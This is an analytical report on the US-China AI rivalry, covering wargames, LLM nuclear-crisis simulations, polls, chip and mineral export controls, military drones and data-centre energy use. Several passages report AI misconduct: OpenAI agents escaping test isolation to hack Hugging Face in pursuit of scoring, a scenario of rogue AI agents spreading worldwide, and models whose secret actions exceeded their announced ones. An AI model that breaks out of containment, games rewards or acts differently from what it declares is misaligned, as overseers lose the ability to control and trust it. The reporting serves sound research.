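The rules are a more likely reason. On the last turn, a team could win by deploying its AI, and a dice roll decided whether the AI was safe. If the roll went badly, the players only lost a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the race is partly an assumption of the design. The cheating is somewhat more informative, because the same teams had just agreed to cooperate. But the facilitator's private question about whether a team wanted to cheat also reminded the team that it could.

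The frequencies are also rough, because the same three people ran the games, helped design them and wrote up the results, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing China typically acted more responsibly and predictably than teams playing the United States. This is evidence of how the players imagined Beijing, but only weak evidence of how it would behave.

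Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the formal models, such a guarantee makes restraint easier by raising the value of a safe loss. The facilitators also found cyber build-ups more destabilising than conventional military ones, perhaps because teams could hide the cyber build-ups. They judged that the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and then agreeing on a treaty with strict verification.

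### When American players want to work with China

RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of "Day After" exercises. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior national security advisers. They face an AI crisis in two stages and recommend a response at each. Girven, whose team runs the series, counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios.

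*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and was asking for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's programme or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

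Of the games covered here, this one comes closest to testing the threshold in the formal models. The players who thought losing control was the greater danger were the ones who favoured restraint. However, the sessions cannot establish that this fear came before their support for restraint, because someone who already distrusts Beijing has a reason to play down any danger that would call for working with it.

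The players also disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected an important advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Such a belief could therefore make a government both more hostile and less careful.

A separate *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The response players preferred depended on whom they blamed for the attack.

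| Suspected source of the attack | What the players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| **China** | Treat it as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| **An AI outside human control** | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

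The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help contain a rogue AI. A wrong guess in the first hours about who was responsible could destroy the cooperation both countries needed. The players wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks, and they looked for steps that would help no matter who was behind the attack, such as isolating compromised data centres. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing might also help, but only if each side believed what the other told it.

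The scenario is more plausible than it was in 2025. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a test. OpenAI could explain what had happened, but an attack that crossed borders during a crisis might arouse much more suspicion.

Nobody played China in these two RAND scenarios, so they can show when Americans might want to cooperate but not whether Beijing would agree. RAND Europe and its partners have used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 officials, who played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

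In one game in July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had an AI agent play China. Members of two House committees played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan. Over three moves, the two sides divided limited resources among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and then shifted towards software that the American team had left exposed.

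The game is useful for finding weak points in a defence, but it does not test cooperation. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, so it had learned from a record of attacks. The game scored each side on how it placed its resources, and neither side had the option of making a deal.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run games more cheaply if language models play all the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises two early attempts from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

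Payne's own study used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, a model announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne varied what was at stake and whether the game had a deadline.

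Nuclear threats appeared in every game. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three higher levels. Tactical weapons are meant for military forces in the disputed area, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
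| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the program simulated an accident by replacing its choice with a more extreme one. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 7% of choices.

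GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of its six without. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini's written reasoning cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 ended the game with a nuclear escalation on the last turn. This fits the argument that a race could look safe for years and become dangerous near the end. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Each model also made only 14 appearances, so a single appearance changes its percentages by about seven points.

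The results also bear on whether rivals can build trust through small promises. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. An opponent that had judged Claude by its early record would have underestimated how aggressively it would act at the nuclear level.

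These games are weak evidence about how people would behave. Human leaders do make concessions in nuclear crises, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than surrender during training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The format could also matter, since every game had a winner and a model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed.

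The results matter more directly if governments use such models as advisers. The leaders of the United States and China said in 2026 that people should control military decisions, but a person in control could still rely on a model that never recommends a concession. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested and may behave differently.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) studied nuclear escalation between the United States and China. It used language models to generate hypotheses, examined them in an exercise with 15 people from policy, political and defence backgrounds, and then ran more simulations. The exercise is a sensible safeguard, but 15 people are too few to establish how often a pattern would occur.

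### What the public tells pollsters

The most quoted poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban. In October 2025 it reported that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed thought developers should not build superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. That figure includes people who thought nobody should ever build it.

The result is good evidence that most Americans do not want to rush ahead, but the question leaves out the possible downsides of waiting, which makes waiting for safety sound like an easy choice. Respondents who wanted to wait may have assumed that China would wait too.

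Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%. But that poll, from May 2023, found that 61% of respondents believed AI threatened humanity's future. People can think a technology is dangerous and still want their own country to build it first. In another 2023 poll, by YouGov, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development, so many supporters probably had other worries, such as jobs or misinformation.

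Opinion in China is harder to measure. People there may be reluctant to criticise a technology that the state promotes, and online polls reach mainly educated people in cities. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. This suggests that Chinese users are more enthusiastic about the AI they already have. It is little evidence of their views on superintelligence, since a person can like translation software and still fear a system that nobody can switch off. It also doesn't show whether people in China would want to work with the United States.

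Public opinion is also a poor guide to what either government will do, because few Americans choose a president for his AI policy and the Chinese government does not face competitive national elections. The American government still treats AI as a contest despite the public's caution, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What AI researchers expect

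AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, though not necessarily more about how states behave. Rendall and colleagues report that 2,778 of them, surveyed in 2023, gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner.

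Progress at that speed would make a lead more valuable but leave less time to check whether a system was safe, so the forecast can strengthen the case for both racing and stopping.

The researchers also disagreed about the danger, and at most about half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The disagreement matters because a pause is harder to justify in the formal models when the risk is lower.

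### Which danger people would rather accept

Restraint depends on whether people think losing control of AI would be considerably worse than losing the race. A poll that asks only whether they fear AI leaves out how bad they think losing the race would be. Suppose 64 people in 100 want to withhold superintelligence until it is safe. If 40 of those 64 assume China will hold back too, and would support waiting only if China does too, just 24 would still want to wait once they learned that China was racing. If only 10 hold that view, 54 would still want to wait. The published figure would be 64 percent in both cases.

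A survey experiment could test whether support for an American AI pause depends on what China does. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that China had agreed to pause and accepted inspections, and the rest that China was still racing. If support was about the same in both groups, that would suggest people see loss of control as the greater danger whatever China does. If support was much lower in the second group, that would suggest something like the trust dilemma, and proof of Chinese compliance might change more minds than further warnings about AI.

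Some of the players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario already held the belief needed for restraint. But six sessions with selected participants cannot show how common that belief is in Washington, and they provide no evidence about Beijing.

The teams' behaviour in Intelligence Rising suggests that the belief may not be enough. Many of those players knew about the risk of catastrophe, yet none waited when their own team was about to deploy. RAND's players were giving advice at the start of a crisis, whereas these teams were one move from winning. The stakes were imaginary in both games, but a real government might also find it easier to accept limits before it knows who will win. If so, an agreement is more likely to hold when states make it early and do not leave the final decision to whoever is ahead.

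## The record so far: has the rivalry made states less secure?

Since October 2022, the rivalry has fairly clearly made both the United States and China less secure in one way, because each has cut off, or threatened to cut off, supplies that the other's industry and armed forces need. It is much harder to say whether war has become more likely, since both governments have so far pulled back before their disputes got out of hand.

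### Chips against minerals

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines | |
| **October 2023** | Tightens the restrictions | |
| **December 2024** | Widens the chip controls | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| **April 2025** | Announces worldwide tariffs | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
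| **September and October 2025** | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Broadens its rare earth controls |
| **November 2025** | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the minerals ban and the broader rare earth controls for a year |
| **December 2025 and January 2026** | Allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Lets few of the chips in |
| **November 2026** | Restricts the renting of chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its suspensions |

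The US Commerce Department intended its first controls to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that would help it modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The original rule covered a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links on the versions it sold in China. In October 2023 the department replaced the data-speed test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area.

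China imposed its December 2024 ban one day after the Biden administration widened the chip controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the ban has two parts. The first, which Beijing later suspended, generally prohibited sales of the three minerals to any American buyer. The second still prohibits selling the American military goods that have both civilian and military uses. The American military thus lost a supplier after the United States tried to restrict the Chinese military's supply of technology.

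Not every round concerned AI. China's rare earth controls of April 2025 followed President Trump's tariffs, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes this rule as closing a loophole. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in South Korea that October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the mineral controls had helped to make Washington back down. A likely reason is that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025.

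The licensed sales of H200 chips followed a different theory of security from the 2022 controls, which were meant to deprive China of advanced chips. Nvidia argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would only help their Chinese competitors. The H200 is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best chip but about six times as powerful as the best one China could previously buy. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms: Chinese buyers together could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought for domestic use, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

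Beijing then restricted the imports itself. Its economic planning agency must approve each purchase, a system that closely copies the American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, together about 5% of the more than 400,000 that they and Alibaba had American permission to buy. Regulators steered most of the rest to Hong Kong, which has too few data centres to run them, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports. In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China without explaining why.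 About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they had been able to rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips that are already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The dispute between the United States and China also burdens other countries. Singapore, Malaysia,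 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for most advanced chips because Washington thinks smugglers send chips to China through them.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out. On 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months.

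### What the order of events can prove

When one government acts after the other, it may have reasons other than retaliation. China's export ban of December 2024 is the strongest case for retaliation, because it came so quickly, singled out the United States and covered materials that chipmakers need. It is less clear that Beijing was retaliating when it broadened its rare earth controls in October 2025. The change came soon after the American rule on subsidiaries, but officials may have been drafting it for months, and the two countries were also fighting over tariffs.

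The suspensions are in some ways better evidence than the escalations. Both governments suspended measures in the same month as part of the same truce, so they were evidently using the measures as bargaining tools. But the truce also covered tariffs, and nobody can say how much of the conflict would have remained without AI.

The events of November 2026 count against the idea that each restriction automatically produces another. Beijing had been provoked, and its suspension of an existing ban was due to expire in three days, but it still extended the suspension. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Chinese officials saw that the American government was divided and wanted to keep Trump on their side. The extension was for two months, so Beijing can also still threaten to impose the ban. The day after the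 extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

This record cannot show whether war has become more likely. Relations were already getting worse over trade and Taiwan before October 2022, so a comparison with earlier years would not separate the effects of the AI rivalry from those of the other disputes. The loss of secure supplies is easier to attribute to the rivalry because the governments named the goods, the buyers and the dates.

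### Did the controls slow China or make it more self-reliant?

They probably did both, in different parts of the industry. Chinese companies increasingly use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), but most still need Nvidia's chips for training. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train one of its models on Huawei's Ascend chips and then went back to Nvidia.

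According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but got 16,000. He estimated Huawei's total output for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be shared among all Chinese AI companies, and expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

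The number of chips a company can rent affects how long it takes to train a model. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If developers achieve 40% of that rate, 10,000 chips would take roughly a month to do the 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the new rule's limit of 750 chips, the same work would take roughly 13 months. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a service or train a small model, but it would struggle to train frontier models. The rule may therefore slow China more than earlier ones did, if it works. Its effects will not be visible before early 2027, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*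 (2026). The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its control, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The case that the controls hastened China's self-reliance rests largely on what happened to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was campaigning against the controls, so he had a reason to stress the damage. Beijing also caused part of the fall. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in an earlier chip, and the government then barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

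China already wanted its own chip industry when the American controls began, having set up a national chip fund eight years earlier, in 2014. The controls plausibly made Beijing willing to give up more for independence. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese companies tried to go back to Nvidia, but their own government stopped most of them. That suggests relaxing the controls will not undo their effect. Washington has also tried to hold back Huawei directly. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

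The result for American security is mixed. The United States has gained time while Chinese labs are short of training chips. But it has lost influence over China, which used to depend on American chips, and has given Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The same 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are some of the best evidence that the Chinese state is not in an all-out race. If they could all work together, they would finish the training run calculated above in about half a day. If the government believed that superintelligence was near and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, it would hardly leave the chips idle to protect domestic chipmakers.

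Nearly all leading Chinese models are also open-weight, which is an odd policy for a state that hopes to keep a decisive lead. Kyle Chan likewise told Congress that China's policy centres on wide adoption of AI rather than on artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even the United States has been racing consistently, since it loosened its chip controls more than once.

Some Chinese companies, however, clearly want to reach the frontier. If the transcript is genuine, Liang requested 200,000 chips to compete there, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The state may be starting to support this aim. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that regulators let in the first H200s so that leading developers could keep training cutting-edge models.

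Beijing's restrictions are also compatible with a slower race. A government that expected the contest to last ten years might accept a worse position now in exchange for a chip supply that nobody could cut off later. The evidence therefore counts against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence more than against a long-term ambition to build it. This matters because the argument that America must hurry depends on a rival that might build it within a few years.

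### Pressure from states and pressure from companies

The formal models treat each country as a single player, but countries have not looked like single players over the last two years. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, for example, but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its writing. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong attributes the rule to domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments. A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in promoting that explanation, but the Commerce Department's announcement gives it some support.

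The rule also came days after Huang resigned. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls. A week after the rule came out, Trump helped get him reinstated. Both the timing of the rule and Huang's return are hard to explain if Washington is simply reacting to Beijing.

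Companies have helped create the sense of a race. Rendall and colleagues say the technology industry does much of the lobbying for a competitive policy, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They draw on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, whose subtitle calls technology companies "power brokers" in the supposed race. They also quote an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But while Nvidia cited competition with China as a reason to sell chips there, other companies cite it as a reason to keep chips out.

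Much of the pressure to release models quickly probably comes from commercial competition rather than rivalry between states. If China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers, investors and staff. Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, so a leading American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab. The chip controls, however, would not exist without the rivalry with China, and only a government could have imposed them.

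An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. Even if the two governments trusted each other completely, companies could still cut corners to beat a competitor in the same city. Domestic regulation could deal with that, but the rivalry with China is one of the main arguments against it.

### Safety rules and the argument from China

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and will be safer as a result. The clearest American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument, though popular, did not always win. OpenAI had similarly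 warned the White House in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

According to Abiri, giving up rules would deliver security only if it produced a lasting lead, the rules were seriously slowing progress, and the extra speed were worth more to national security than the lost protection. He thinks all three assumptions fail.

His argument that a lead would not last is sound, although his main figure is poor evidence for it. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but percentage gaps of that kind mean little. Better estimates, which put the gap at four to nine months, also suggest that a lead gained by skipping a safety rule would be short.

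The second assumption is harder to judge. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and AI may be different. Reporting accidents takes a company almost no time, but pausing training until outside testers are satisfied could delay it by months. The argument from China is therefore weak against a reporting rule but has some force against a mandatory pause. Since August 2023, China itself has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many public chatbots. Those assessments are largely about political content, but they show that a competitor can regulate and stay close to the frontier.

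The reply to Abiri is that American leadership is itself the best defence. In a 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. A short lead can be valuable in some cases. An American lab that is first to build a model that finds software flaws can help companies repair them before a hostile state has a similar model.

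A six-month lead protects hospitals and power stations only if engineers spend those months on repairs and the developer keeps the model from leaking or being misused. Testing and security rules are a way to make sure that happens. The reply is therefore a good argument for staying ahead, but not for removing the rules that make a lead useful. Abiri goes too far in the other direction when he says the only way to win is not to play, since the states that keep competing would still have their models.

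The rivalry does not explain every setback for AI safety. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the US government dismissed most of its employees who worked on AI, including some who worked on safety. It did so as part of a general dismissal of recent recruits to save money, and competition with China had little to do with it.

### Armed forces

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build drones and robots for all the armed services. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs Congress to approve it (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). It would be the country's twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019.

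Hegseth's reasons were mostly about cost and the pace of war. Cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have made precise weapons affordable, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The American armed forces would have reason to buy drones even if China were friendly. An earlier programme, Replicator, is more directly linked to the rivalry. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said the aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

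China is moving in the same direction. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. The parade is evidence of what the government wants others to see, but much weaker evidence of how well the equipment works. Each side can cite the other's programme as the reason for its own, which is how the security dilemma works. But both are also copying what succeeds in Ukraine, so the similarity between their programmes does not prove that they are mainly reacting to each other.

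Military demand can also put pressure on a company's safety limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain tasks involving surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. According to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*, a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the government had illegally retaliated. Anthropic kept its policy, but other suppliers now know that a refusal can lead to such a designation.

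Whether these weapons make the two countries less secure depends partly on how reliable the weapons are. Rendall and colleagues point out that adversaries can still manipulate frontier models with carefully chosen inputs, and that officers may trust a system's judgement too much in a crisis. An army that adopts AI quickly because its rival is doing so could therefore end up with more weapons and less control over them. American and Chinese forces have never used such weapons against each other, so this danger is plausible but has not been directly tested.

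### An attack that no state ordered

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated while they took a test of hacking skills. METR, a research group that investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

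Both companies are American, and the attack did not become a dispute between governments. But the agents did not choose their target by nationality. Hugging Face hosts models for developers worldwide, including the main Chinese labs, and a Chinese company's server might have been just as useful to them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese state bank, Beijing would have spent those days looking at what appeared to be an American cyberattack. An incident channel would have let the two governments talk in the meantime, but neither could have explained the attack until OpenAI had worked out what happened.

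## Energy, water and minerals: how much strain the rivalry adds

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of servers that need electricity to compute and electricity or water for cooling. In 2025 the world's data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. Estimates of the total are fairly reliable, but nobody has measured how much of it is due to the rivalry between the United States and China. Any answer depends on a guess about what companies would have built anyway.

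### What data centres consume

Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. It does not meter data centres. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, estimates how much power each one draws, and adds cooling and other overheads. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) put consumption at 415 TWh in 2024. In a follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) gave these figures by region, in TWh:

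| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) | Growth, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 183 | 224 | 426 | 202 |
| **China** | 102 | 117 | 277 | 160 |
| **Europe** | 68 | 72 | 114 | 42 |
| **Everywhere else** | 63 | 72 | 128 | 56 |
| **World** | 416 | 485 | 945 | 460 |

The United States and China account for almost four-fifths of the expected growth. The world figure for 2030 could range from 833 to 1,008 TWh, depending mainly on how quickly people adopt AI and how long the shortages of chips and grid connections last.

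AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, because they also store photographs, stream films and process bank payments. Sites built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, and that their share of all data-centre electricity will rise from three-tenths to about half by 2030. On these figures, AI is responsible for at least two-thirds of the growth in data centres' total use.

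Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year at the time of the 2025 report. This is less than half a percent of the world's energy-related emissions, which the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put at nearly 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The agency now expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity.

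Water is harder to measure. In 2025 the agency estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in a peer-reviewed article in *Patterns* that AI alone consumed between 313 and 765 billion litres in 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on whether they include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, so they are a poor basis for comparing countries.

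Among minerals, gallium is the main concern. It is used in power electronics that regulate voltage inside data centres, and almost all of it comes from China. The IEA expects data centres in 2030 to need more than 10% of the gallium the world now produces.

### How much would companies build anyway?

The simplest explanation for the boom is that companies expect to make money from it. According to the IEA, the largest cloud companies and their newer competitors plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, more than the entire American energy sector invested in 2024. The Institute for Economics and Peace points out on its website Vision of Humanity that private investors are paying for most of this contest, whereas governments paid for most of the Cold War one.

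Data centres' electricity use also suggests commercial demand. The IEA reports that AI now uses more energy for inference than for training, and customers pay for much of that inference.

Training a single model takes little electricity by comparison. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 chips, the run would have taken about 7 million chip-hours, on the assumptions used earlier for Chinese training runs. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that comes to about 0.01 TWh, less than a ten-thousandth of what China's data centres used in 2025. Labs also run many experiments before the final run, which together use far more electricity. But even dozens of duplicated training runs would barely change the national totals.

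Government support makes it harder to tell how much strain the rivalry adds. At least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres by late 2025, but they were competing with one another more than with China. Beijing has subsidised computing too, and in 2025 China registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each. Yet senior Chinese officials, including Xi Jinping, have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

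Outsiders cannot tell how much data-centre capacity is for customers and how much is for a race to superintelligence, because companies do not disclose what share goes to each use. The IEA calculates that ten billion chatbot queries a day would take less than 4 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each. The rest of the planned capacity must be for other things, such as training, video, AI agents and business software.

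Rivalry between states could still add to the total in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Duplicate data centres

Governments increasingly want AI computing in their own countries. The European Union aims to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, India has adopted new tax breaks, and developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts (GW) of projects in the Middle East, where installed capacity is about 0.4 GW. The IEA attributes government support to concerns about digital sovereignty and security as well as economic competitiveness.

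A new data centre in France adds little to the world's electricity use if it takes over work from one in Virginia. Duplication is wasteful mainly because servers draw power even when they have nothing to do. The agency models a server's power use as follows:

power = (maximum − idle) × utilisation + idle

Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle. If it is busy 80% of the time, it draws 8.4 kilowatts on average. If two countries each insist on having their own server and split the same work between them, each server is busy 40% of the time and draws 5.2 kilowatts on average. Together they draw 10.4 kilowatts, or 24% more, and someone also has to build the second server.

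This can happen only if there are enough chips for both countries. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, may last until at least late 2027. Until then, a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is unavailable to another buyer, so national ambitions mostly change where the electricity is used. China's domestic chip industry is an exception, because it makes chips that would not otherwise exist. The Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong are also wasteful, because factories used energy and minerals to make chips that are sitting unused.

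### Fossil plants and permits

The Trump administration has repeatedly used the AI contest to argue for more fossil power. The White House complained in its AI Action Plan that American energy capacity had stagnated while China built out its grid. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for places where coal plants could power AI data centres. In July he eased federal permitting for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

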